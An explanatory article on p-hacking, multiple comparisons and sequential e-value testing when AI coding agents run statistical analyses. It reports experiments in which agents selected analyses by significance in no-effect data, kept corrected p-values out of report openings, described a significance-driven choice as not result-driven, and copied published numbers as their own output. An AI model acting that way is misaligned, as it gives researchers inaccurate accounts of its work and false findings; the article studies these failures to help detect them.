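# Multiple comparisons and p-hacking when AI agents run many experiments automatically

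## How automated search produces significant results by chance

Multiple comparisons means running many statistical tests, so that some reach significance by chance. P-hacking means choosing data, analyses or stopping points, intentionally or not, by whether they give a significant result. Both problems are much older than modern artificial intelligence, but they matter more now because researchers have begun to hand data analysis to agents, which are language models that plan, write and run code, read the results and decide what to do next. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. An agent can propose a hypothesis, test it, discard it and try another without a person stepping in, and the usual measures of statistical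 significance do not account for this repeated testing.

### What a significance test promises

In a drug trial, one random group of patients gets the drug and another gets a placebo. Researchers test whether they can reject the null hypothesis that there is no effect, which here means that both groups recover equally fast on average. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the groups' average recovery times differ by two days and p = 0.03, a gap of two days or more would occur in 3% of such trials if the drug had no effect.

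Before the trial, the researcher picks a threshold α, usually 0.05. If the p-value is at or below α, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, such as concluding that a useless drug works. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, so a trial with power 0.8 detects a working drug four times in five.

A p-value does not give the probability that the drug works. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, lists that reading among the common mistakes. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds an assumption that traditional definitions leave out, which is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. If somebody did, a small p-value may reflect that choice rather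 than any effect of the drug.

In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) simulated 100,000 tests comparing two groups with identical true means. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% of them fell at or below 0.05. Testing a true null hypothesis therefore amounts to drawing a random number between 0 and 1, so anyone who runs enough tests will get a small p-value by chance.

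### The arithmetic of many tests

A family is the full set of tests over which a researcher controls an error rate, for example twenty blood markers that a laboratory compares between patients and healthy people. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one Type I error in the family. If all m null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, each test avoids the error with probability 1 − α, and the family-wise error rate is

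1 − (1 − α)^m.

If twenty markers unrelated to the disease are tested independently at α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. With a hundred markers, it is 99.4%. Markers in the same blood sample tend to be correlated, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but the expected number stays at one per twenty tests.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false. In a gene screen with an FDR of 10%, an average of one in every ten reported genes is a false positive. Researchers who want a list of leads can often accept that rate, whereas a regulator approving a single drug would care more about avoiding any error.

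How large the false share gets depends on how many of the hypotheses were right to begin with. Colquhoun works through 1,000 tests in which 100 hypotheses describe real effects. With power 0.8 the tests find 80 of them. Of the 900 others, 5% come out significant anyway, which makes 45. The researcher then reports 125 findings, of which 36% are false, even though every test kept its promise of a 5% Type I error rate. More generally, if π is the fraction of hypotheses that are true,

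false share = α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + power × π).

| Real effects among 1,000 hypotheses | Power | Real effects found | False positives | False share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | about 50 | 86% |

The last row resembles mass screening for a rare disease, where most people who test positive are healthy. It is also the main concern with automated hypothesis generation. If an agent proposes ten times as many hypotheses and the additional ones are mostly poor guesses, π falls and the false share rises, even if every test is run correctly.

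Colquhoun called this quantity the false discovery rate, but in his *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra* (2015) he conceded that the name might have been a mistake, because specialists in multiple comparisons already used it in a different context. The distinction matters because a correction for multiple comparisons, applied to a single test, returns the original p-value, so it does not protect someone who tests one implausible hypothesis.

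Selecting results by significance also exaggerates effect sizes. In Colquhoun's simulations with a true difference of 1, the average difference among significant results was 1.14, because experiments that overestimated the difference by chance were more likely to pass the threshold. An agent that uses a significant result to plan its next step will therefore, on average, overestimate the effect.

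### Three routes to a false positive

A researcher can test many hypotheses, test one hypothesis with many different analyses, or keep testing one hypothesis as more data come in. All three raise the Type I error rate, but they require different remedies.

The blood markers are an example of testing many hypotheses. The family of tests is easy to count if someone records every test, including the failures. With that record, the researcher can require smaller p-values or use a procedure that controls the false discovery rate (FDR).

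When many analyses test the same hypothesis, counting them is not enough to work out the false positive rate. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated the rate by generating 15,000 random samples with no real effect, 20 observations per group, and analysing each in flexible ways that psychologists commonly used. A researcher who measured two correlated outcomes and reported whichever of the two, or their average, was significant got a false positive 9.5% of the time. Choosing whether to control for gender, with or without its interaction with the treatment, gave 11.7%. Running three experimental conditions and choosing which to compare gave 12.6%. A researcher who did all of these things, and also collected ten more observations per group whenever the first test was not significant, found a significant effect in 60.7% of samples. With a stricter threshold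 of 0.01, the rate was still 21.5%.

Simmons and colleagues considered lowering α to compensate but rejected the idea. Nobody can say which choices, or how many, contributed to a given finding, and a vague rule for the adjustment would give researchers another choice to make. Other remedies don't require counting the choices. Researchers can fix the analysis before seeing the data, or test the result on data the search did not use.

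Testing repeatedly as data accumulate raises the false-positive rate even when the analysis stays the same. In another simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher began with 10 observations per group, ran the same test after each additional observation per group, and stopped when the result was significant or each group had 50 observations. The false-positive rate was 22%. Testing only after every 20 additional observations per group lowered it to 12.7%, still more than double the nominal rate. They also cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at interim results before deciding when to stop collecting data. If the researcher has planned the number of looks, a smaller significance threshold at each look can control the false-positive rate. For open-ended searches, statisticians have developed measures of evidence, such as e-values, that stay valid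 whenever the researcher stops.

Real studies combine these routes. To show how easily this can produce a false result, Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment and reported that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard a different song (p = 0.040). The numbers were all accurate, but the first version of the report left out a third song, about a dozen other questions participants had answered, and that the team had checked for significance after roughly every ten people. It also left out that the result depended on controlling for the age of the participants' fathers, and that p was 0.33 without that control.

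### Why neither p-hacking nor forking paths needs intent

Simmons and colleagues blamed p-hacking on ambiguity about the right analysis and the wish to find something, not on cheating. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found that the cut-off for discarding responses as too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any one of those cut-offs is defensible, but a researcher who tries several and keeps the one that "worked" has p-hacked, even if they sincerely come to believe it is the most sensible.

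Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem can arise even when the researcher runs only one test. Let y be the data, φ the analysis choices (which cases to exclude, which variables to control for, which groups to compare) and T(y; φ) the resulting test. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ before seeing y. In fishing, the researcher computes T(y; φ) for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken thought most scientists instead made reasonable choices after looking at the data and ran a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but would have run a different test if the data had been different.

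Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it is about health care or the military. A difference found only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, but so would one found only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. One scientific hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical hypotheses, and the data influence which one the researchers test.

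Suppose there is no effect, and a researcher plots the difference between the parties for men and for women, two groups of equal size and variability, then tests only the larger difference. The larger difference has the smaller p-value, so this single test is significant whenever either test would have been, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With ten subgroups, the probability is 40%. Gelman (2018) points out in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* that the defence "I only did one comparison" is accurate but does not help, and he treats choices made while cleaning the data the same way as choices of test.

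Gelman and Loken admit that it might seem unfair to fault people for analyses they never ran. They answer that a p-value refers to data that never occurred, so anyone who uses one has already accepted that it matters what would have happened with other data. I see no way around this argument for anyone who wants to keep the p-value's guarantee. The practical effect depends on the study, and Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurement.

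### What changes when an agent runs the search

An agent faces the same choices. Gunsilius and colleagues describe one asked to study the effect of a minimum wage on employment. It looks at the data, sees a larger response among teenagers than among adults, and reports a correctly computed test for teenagers. The agent has used the same data to choose the question and to answer it, which can happen even when it isn't hunting for significance. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data containing no effects, the agents reported significant p-values between 54% and 98% of the time.

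The biggest change is that each attempt now takes far less time and effort. Trying another specification used to take a person an afternoon, which roughly limited the search. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) compares the new situation to an angler who fishes dozens of times, with almost no effort per cast, and shows only the biggest catch. Because many attempts are near-copies of each other, the paper uses the family-wise formula with an effective number of independent analyses instead of the raw count. If there is no real effect and each effectively independent attempt has a 2% chance of looking convincing, the chance that at least one of twenty does is 33%.

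Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, runs for up to 12 hours on one dataset and one open-ended objective (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). The average run launches about 200 agent rollouts, which are separate agents working on separate tasks. Of these, 166 analyse data and 36 search the literature, and together they execute about 42,000 lines of code. The paper gives no count of significance tests, but if each data-analysis rollout ran a single test of a true null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, about eight would be significant by chance.

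A run ends in three or four discovery narratives, each based on eight or nine rollouts, so most of the 200 rollouts don't appear directly in the findings. Mitchener and colleagues link every claim to the code or paper behind it, and independent scientists judged 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis to be accurate. That is useful evidence about coding errors but weak evidence about chance findings, because a fluke in a dataset is still there when a second analyst examines the same dataset. For one discovery, the team had an agent retest the claim five times on the data that had suggested it, and all five attempts supported it. The stronger check in the same paper tested a claim about ageing neurons on a dataset from another research group, where the pattern held but the effect was smaller.

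Most other systems' results come with less information. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every analysis they conducted. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems, mostly for research in computing and machine learning, and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Readers can learn from the code how a system can search, but not how many attempts preceded the one in the paper.

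An agent also reads each result before choosing the next test, so no one can list the full family of tests in advance. Ten successive choices between two options lead to 1,024 possible analyses, of which the agent may carry out only one. Correcting for the tests it actually ran is not enough, because a different dataset would have led it to run different ones.

Fishing and forking paths are easier to check for in agents than in people. A user can log every command an agent executes, including abandoned attempts, which exposes fishing. The log doesn't reveal forking paths, because the alternative analyses were never run. To check for those, a user can rerun the agent from the same prompt on altered data and see which analysis it selects. Gunsilius and colleagues treat what an agent would have done with other data as a frequency to estimate, whereas Gelman and Loken could only guess at what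 a psychologist would have done.

This check assumes that the prompt is fixed and was chosen without reference to the data, which is not always true in practice. For one of the Kosmos discoveries, the team generated reports after 8 and after 35 iterations. They preferred the narrative in the earlier report and wrote new titles and summaries by hand to steer the final version, a decision that rerunning the agent would not reproduce.

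## How often agents report effects that are not there

To count an agent's false positives, researchers test it on data where they know the treatment has no effect, because in ordinary research data nobody knows for certain which effects are real. They simulate a trial of a treatment that does nothing, or they take a real trial and shuffle the record of who received the treatment, which breaks any link between treatment and outcome but leaves everything else in place. Any significant treatment effect the agent reports is then a false positive.

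### Trials of a programme that does nothing

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half of the participants at each site joined the programme. The data contained nine outcomes, from monthly earnings to psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. The codebook specified a regression of an outcome on the treatment, and the agent chose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the control variables. The researchers told the agent that the team needed one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study. They also asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

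The four agents differed a good deal, but even the most restrained of them reported a significant effect more often than not.

| Agent | Runs reporting p ≤ 0.05 with no real effects | Independent tests that would give the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |

The last column is calculated by solving the family-wise formula, 1 − 0.95^m, for the number of tests m, rather than by counting tests. Testing each of the 18 outcome measures once would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time if the measures were independent, and probably less often because they are not. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 usable runs, so it must have run well over one test per outcome. Subgroups and alternative control variables make many more tests possible.

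When Opus 5.5, Sonnet and Sol reported a significant finding, they usually also counted their tests, and each agent's median count was between 312 and 378. If Opus searched as widely in its other runs, it almost certainly found significant results there too and led with something else. That would show restraint, but Opus still reported a false positive in more than half of the trials.

The error came from the agents choosing an analysis program after looking at the results, not from the programs themselves. When Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on new data with no effect, the programs rejected the null hypothesis between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, close to the nominal 5%.

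Simulated data might provoke odd behaviour, so the team repeated the experiment with Luna on data from three published economics studies, using 34 altered datasets for each. They shuffled the treatment in a trial of a workplace wellness programme and in a trial that gave mothers financial information, and they added a made-up treatment to a survey experiment on ethical shopping. Luna reported a significant effect in 100% of the wellness datasets, 97.1% of the financial-information datasets and 94.1% of the shopping datasets. The researchers had removed names, relabelled variables and changed the years so that Luna would not recognise the studies, and they found no mention of the studies' authors or titles in 24,542 session logs.

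These rates describe only an open-ended request under mild pressure. Someone who fixes one hypothesis and one analysis beforehand should get the programs' own error rate of about 5%. But "find us something worth following up" is an ordinary request to make about a new dataset, and the prompt did not invite misconduct.

A significant p-value also does less harm if the report makes clear how the agent found it. Opus, Sonnet and Sol corrected for multiple comparisons in nearly all of their significant findings, and Luna did so in 58%, but no agent ever returned the corrected value as the headline p-value. The opening of the report gave the corrected value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent, and 31% to 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason for doubt. Someone who read the whole report would often find the warning, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph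 would miss it, as would a script that extracts the p-value and passes it to another agent.

An agent's explanation of a result doesn't guard against false findings. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude a dataset of pure noise and getting back attractive graphs and a plausible story for each spurious finding. This is one anecdote, not a measurement, but it shows why a reader shouldn't treat a good mechanism as independent support for a result, since an agent can write one for any result.

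### What a significant result is worth after such a search

Kamitani and Shirakawa offer a way to turn false-positive rates into a statement about evidence. Let T mean that the claimed effect is real and C that the result looks convincing. By Bayes's theorem, seeing C multiplies the odds of T by the likelihood ratio

Λ = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T).

The numerator cannot exceed 1, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on the denominator, which is the probability of a convincing result when there is no effect. As that probability approaches the numerator, Λ approaches 1, where a convincing result is no evidence of an effect.

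*Phantom Evidence* is a conceptual paper, but the trials by Gunsilius and colleagues provide numbers for a rough calculation. In a second set of simulations, the programme raised employment after 12 months by 6.2 percentage points, and Luna reported a significant finding (p ≤ 0.05) in every usable run. Luna also reported one 98% of the time when the programme had no effect, so the likelihood ratio is 1.00/0.98, or 1.02. A test of 12-month employment fixed in advance detected the same 6.2-point effect 78.8% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 16 at a 5% false-positive rate.

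If one programme in ten works, as in Colquhoun's example, 64% of the fixed test's significant results would come from programmes that work. For Luna the share would be 10%, the same as the share of all programmes that work. For Opus, the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate cannot be higher than 1/0.54, or 1.9, even if it detects every real effect. A finding can also be false when the programme works. In 12 of the 99 trials with the real employment effect, Luna led with an outcome that the programme had not changed.

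This calculation treats p = 0.04 and p = 0.000001 alike, although a very small p-value could still favour a real effect after a wide search. The calculation applies when a reader checks only whether the result was significant, as many readers and automated pipelines do.

Kamitani and Shirakawa also argue that nothing done after data collection can add information about the effect. The report is based on the data and the judgement is based on the report, so each step can only preserve or lose information. Better figures do not help, and neither does asking a language model to grade the report, unless the grader uses information that is not in the report.

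It helps to measure how often an agent reports an effect when there is none. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the whole analysis, including the selection of results, on a negative control, meaning data from which the effect is absent. In a randomised trial, shuffling the treatment creates such a control. The agent needs the same freedom on the control as in the real analysis, because testing only the final regression would have given a misleadingly low false positive rate of 5% for Luna.

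### Agents with a stated belief

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how starting with an opinion affects an agent's analysis. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief that some researchers hold. Every agent received the same data and the same instruction to analyse them rigorously. No persona contained a request to p-hack or to reach a particular result.

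All the agents in the main experiment ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see the earlier results as it went, and then picked one of its 100 models to report. The 20 agents per persona produced 160 reports in total. Agents with opposing personas reached different conclusions on all four questions, and Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they switched to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4.

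On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human research teams who had analysed the same survey data and stated their views on immigration policy. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration researchers differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. The estimates of agents given pro- and anti-immigration personas differed by 0.020. They still differed by 0.008 when the data were shuffled to remove any relationship between immigration and welfare attitudes, so analytic choices alone can produce a gap. Real countries differ in many related ways, which probably gives an agent more ways to move an estimate than shuffled data does, so the rest of the gap does not necessarily reflect the truth.

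In the logs, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap then widened round by round, as each agent used what it had seen to decide what to try next. In one pair, both agents ran a simple regression and found essentially the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and moved on to models that control for them. Both were reasonable responses that a referee could have asked for.

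Agents widened the gap further when they selected a model to report. On every question, the model they selected matched their persona better than the average model from their last round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the bias, so publishing all 100 models would reveal only part of it.

An agent can also go wrong when it draws conclusions from its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. They separated the methodological choices from the verdict, the step at which a decision rule turns estimates into a claim. Their subtitle describes the agents as "methodologically diverse, empirically consistent, interpretively vulnerable", meaning that agents can choose different methods and still reach similar estimates, and that the weak point is what they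 conclude from them.

### What reviewers can and cannot see

Miao and colleagues asked reviewers whether each reported analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. The reviewers saw a summary with about as much detail as a published paper gives, covering the outcome, sample, control variables, model and method for standard errors. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, found no such error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field also reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, without being told that agents had done the work. At least two of the three found no such error in 31 of the 40 (78%).

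The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the reviewers often disagreed (their agreement score was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and the average reviewer passed only 69%. Even so, the AI reviewer passed opposing personas at similar rates, so poor work on one side does not explain why the personas disagreed. The reviewers were judging whether the chosen model was reasonable, and it usually was, but a summary of one model does not show that the agent had 99 others to choose from.

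A much larger set of runs by Gunsilius and colleagues shows the same thing with a newer model, Luna. They gave it data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, where the minimum wage had risen, with restaurants in Pennsylvania. They asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify, and repeated this on about 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. Two frontier models reviewed the analyses, and 99.5% counted as methodologically sound. Yet the reported p-values bunched just below 0.05. Luna chose each method of measuring employment or handling differences between restaurant chains at least twice, and up to 12.6 times, as often when that method gave the most significant result.

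Luna didn't choose on significance alone. When another employment measure would have given a more significant result, it still used full-time-equivalent staff excluding managers in 39% of runs. Someone reading a single report would have no reason to object to this standard choice. The pattern is visible only across many runs, which journals and referees don't normally have.

Each analysis in the persona experiments took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that price, a hundred runs on shuffled data would cost less than $200. Someone looking for a result to publish could also run a hundred analyses for that amount.

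### The persona effect disappears in newer models

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts and a corrected version of the data. With Sonnet 4.6, they got nearly the same result as Miao and colleagues. Of the anti-immigration agents, 13 of 18 reported a significant negative effect, compared with 12 of 17 in the original experiment. Of the pro-immigration agents, 9 of 19 reported a significant positive effect, compared with 9 of 17 in the original.

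With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the effect vanished. Not one agent reported a significant result in line with its persona.

The two teams also disagree about the size of the original effect, measured as a gap in z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and it is significant at the 0.05 level beyond about ±1.96. Miao and colleagues report an average gap of −5.7 between anti- and pro-immigration agents, compared with −0.6 for the human teams. Gunsilius and colleagues measured the gap in the original paper's supplementary figure and got −4.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5 to −2.9, which excludes −5.7. Their rerun with Sonnet 4.6 gave −4.5.

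The smaller figure looks more likely, since a plot and an independent rerun roughly agree on it. Using it changes little, because a gap of −4.2 is still seven times the human one. The older agents still exaggerated statistical significance far more than they exaggerated effect sizes. The corresponding gaps for Sonnet 5.5 and Luna were 0.4 and 0.2, close to zero and in the opposite direction to the personas.

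The failed replication covers only one of the four questions, immigration. Newer models may still respond to personas on coffee or gut bacteria, where the research literature and the choices the data allow are different. But immigration was the original paper's main result and the only one with a human comparison, and it no longer held about one model generation later.

### Asking for a particular result

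While a persona hints at a conclusion, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues studied more direct pressure in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a Stanford technical report from February 2026. They ran ten sessions for each combination of four papers, eight prompts and two models, or 640 in total. Miao and colleagues, summarizing this study together with a second one, report that standard prompts and prompts that suggested a direction moved the agents' estimates only modestly. They also report that explicit prompts could inflate the estimates, but only with a jailbreak, meaning wording that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse.

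Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues write in *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility* that agents usually behave consistently under normal prompts, but can behave differently when a prompt presents trying different specifications as a valid way to explore the data. Whether an agent refuses to p-hack therefore seems to depend on whether it recognises the request as p-hacking. This makes refusal an unreliable safeguard, because careful analysts also try alternative specifications to check a result.

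Asher and colleagues found modest shifts under standard prompts, while the null trials produced false-positive rates of up to 98%, but the tasks were different. Asher and colleagues started from existing papers, where the question is largely fixed and an agent can only vary how to answer it. In the null trials the agent also chose the question, so it could get a significant result without distorting any single analysis very much.

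Alizadeh and colleagues tested another kind of pressure, using a benchmark of 221 tasks drawn from 54 social science papers. In each task, an agent uses the original code and data to reproduce a published result. Ten of the tasks lacked necessary materials, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. The researchers gave the agent the published paper and asked it to explore defensible alternatives and select whatever came closest to the published findings. On the ten impossible tasks, agents sometimes copied numbers from the paper and presented them as their own output.

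| Correct answers on the ten impossible tasks | Code and data only | With the published paper | With the paper and the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 100% | 63.3% | 70% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 100% | 90% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues describe the nudge as lowering accuracy from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex, but those comparisons use different baselines. Claude Code's 100% comes from runs without the paper, while Codex's 90% comes from runs with it. When both baselines include the paper, the nudge lowered Codex's accuracy but not Claude Code's, which had already fallen once the agent could see the published numbers. Each accuracy figure is based on only 30 answers (ten tasks in three runs), so small differences mean little. Claude Code's drop after it received the paper is large enough to take seriously, and it happened without the nudge.

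Overall accuracy went up under the nudge. Claude Code rose from 93.4% to 94.1%, and Codex rose from 62.1% to either 74.1% or 80.2% (the text and a figure caption give different numbers). Codex gained mainly because the share of tasks on which it failed to produce an answer fell from 17.8% to 0.5%. Someone who tracked only the overall score would have concluded that the nudge helped. It did harm only on the few tasks where the correct response was to say that no answer existed. Looking for effects in null data is much like those tasks.

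### Why one refusal does not predict the next

Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a false positive in 74% of the null trials, although it was careful with the minimum-wage data. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked it for the most statistically compelling finding in that data, it declined, explaining that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. Its choice of analysis also did not depend on significance when they reran it on subsets of the data.

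Sonnet may have shown restraint because it recognised a famous study. It mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, whereas Sol never did. But Sonnet still showed no detectable selection when the researchers disguised the data, so recognition does not explain much of its restraint. The wording may matter more, because a request for the "most statistically compelling" result comes closer to describing p-hacking than a request for a "defensible finding". The minimum-wage question also has a conventional analysis, which compares employment changes in two states, while a trial with 18 outcome measures and no primary one has none. The experiments varied the prompt and the data together, so they cannot separate these explanations.

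Luna's behaviour shows that an agent can resist one kind of pressure and still yield to another. It ignored the immigration personas but reported a significant result in nearly every null trial. Gunsilius and colleagues then put both pressures into one prompt, written as if by a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted the most compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna tested six measures of support for welfare and led with the one that had the clearest estimate, a negative effect of immigration, which is the opposite of what such a client would presumably like. It led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 runs with this prompt and in 11 of 20 runs with an anti-immigration version. The strength of the result affected Luna's choice much more than the politics of the prompt did, even though Luna had written in its log that testing the other measures was a "breadth check, not a result-driven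 decision".

Sonnet 4.6 showed the persona effect on immigration and Sonnet 5.5 did not, so the effect depends on the model generation. All four of the newer agents selected for significance in the null trials, but how strongly they did so varied with the model. It also varied with the task for Sonnet 5.5, from 74% false positives on one task to no detectable selection on another. Nobody has published the same null trials for the models of early 2026, so there is no way to tell whether the problem is getting better or worse.

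Gunsilius and colleagues also cite work by Queen and Zou in which most findings about language models disappeared or weakened within 15 months of publication. The rates from the null trials may become outdated just as quickly. A laboratory that wants to know how often its own agent reports effects that are not there has to measure this with the model version, prompt and kind of data it will use, and measure it again when the model changes.

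## Testing while evidence accumulates: e-values

An agent that runs an online experiment can easily check the results every minute. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes systems that decide after every experiment whether to continue, stop, replicate or change their model. Simulations by Simmons and colleagues showed that stopping an ordinary significance test as soon as p falls below 0.05 inflates the false-positive rate, and an agent can check far more often than a psychologist can. E-values largely solve this problem, but they correct only for the decision about when to stop.

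### How often repeated looks mislead

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates the chance that researchers comparing two identical treatments will find at least one significant difference if they test at the 5% level after each equal batch of patients.

| Number of looks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
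| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The false-positive rate climbs slowly because consecutive looks share most of their data, but it never levels off. Each time the sample doubles, half of it is new, which gives the test a partly fresh chance to cross the significance threshold. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) studied this problem in *Always Valid Inference*, focusing on A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a website or product. With 10,000 observations, a common size for such tests, continuous checking can more than double the false-positive rate. They thought users were right to want to stop early, since waiting has a downside, and that the statistics should change to allow it.

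*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a famous experiment on the benefits of "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion. Her team had tested people in successive batches of about 25, 10, 7 and 5, checking the effect along the way. She wrote that this had seemed at the time like a way to save money.

Clinical trials have long used group-sequential designs, which set stricter thresholds for a planned series of looks at the data. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes the two classic versions. Pocock's design applies the same threshold at every look, a p-value of about 0.016 if there are five looks. O'Brien and Fleming's design starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it later. Both work well for a trial with a fixed timetable, but an agent that decides as it goes may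 not know how many looks it will take.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence, E, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) compares it to a ticket that costs one dollar and pays E dollars once the data are in. If the null hypothesis is true, tickets have no expected profit, so a payout of 20 dollars is a reason to doubt the null hypothesis. The probability of a payout of 20 dollars or more is then at most 5%, because a higher probability would bring the average payout above one dollar. In general, the probability that E reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α.

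An e-process extends this to data that arrive over time. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each new observation, so that the wealth W after t observations is the product of all the payouts so far. The gambler can use everything seen so far to choose the next bet, but has to place it before seeing the next observation. Each bet must be fair or worse under the null hypothesis, which means that

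expected value of W(t), given the past ≤ W(t − 1).

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, under the null hypothesis,

Pr(W(t) ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or after n observations if it never does. No rule for quitting makes a fair game profitable, so the expected wealth at the end is at most 1. Let q be the probability that the gambler reaches 1/α by observation n. Those runs alone contribute at least q/α to the expected wealth, so q/α ≤ 1 and q ≤ α. The bound is the same for every n, so it holds however long the gambler plays.

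With α = 0.05, an agent can therefore check after every observation and reject the null hypothesis if its wealth ever reaches 20. It can stop earlier or continue longer than planned, for any reason, and its Type I error rate will still be at most 5%.

Most null hypotheses are less specific than "this coin is fair". The hypothesis that a drug has no effect, for example, doesn't specify how much recovery times vary between patients. To handle this, Ramdas and colleagues imagine playing many games at once on the same data, one against each distribution that the null hypothesis allows. The e-process is the lowest wealth across all the games. Its guarantee depends on the null hypothesis allowing for how the data arise. If the test assumes that patients are independent but they influence each other, wealth can grow even though the drug does nothing.

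### A worked example with a coin

Suppose an agent tests whether a coin is fair by betting that it lands heads with probability 0.6. Each head multiplies its wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For a fair coin the average multiplier is 1, as the definition requires. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the wealth is

1.2^60 × 0.8^40 ≈ 7.5.

An ordinary one-sided test gives p ≈ 0.03 and rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The e-value is 7.5, well short of 20, so the agent cannot reject it. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) uses a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, by which 7.5 is "substantial" evidence and anything between 10 and about 32 is "strong". To reach 20 at the hundredth flip, the agent would need 63 heads, compared with 59 for the ordinary test, because it is allowed to check after every flip.

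The ordinary p-value is valid only if the agent had planned to stop at 100 flips. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) lists criteria for a good measure of evidence, one of which is that the reason for stopping should make no difference. The e-value of 7.5 meets this criterion because it is the same whether the agent planned 100 flips, ran out of budget or stopped because the results looked favorable.

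The agent can also continue flipping. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the natural logarithm of the agent's wealth grows by an average of 0.020 per flip. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) estimates the average sample size by dividing log(1/α) by this growth rate, which gives about 150 flips. An ordinary test needs about the same number to detect this bias with power 0.8. Some sequential runs will take several hundred flips, but an agent that keeps flipping is certain to detect the bias eventually.

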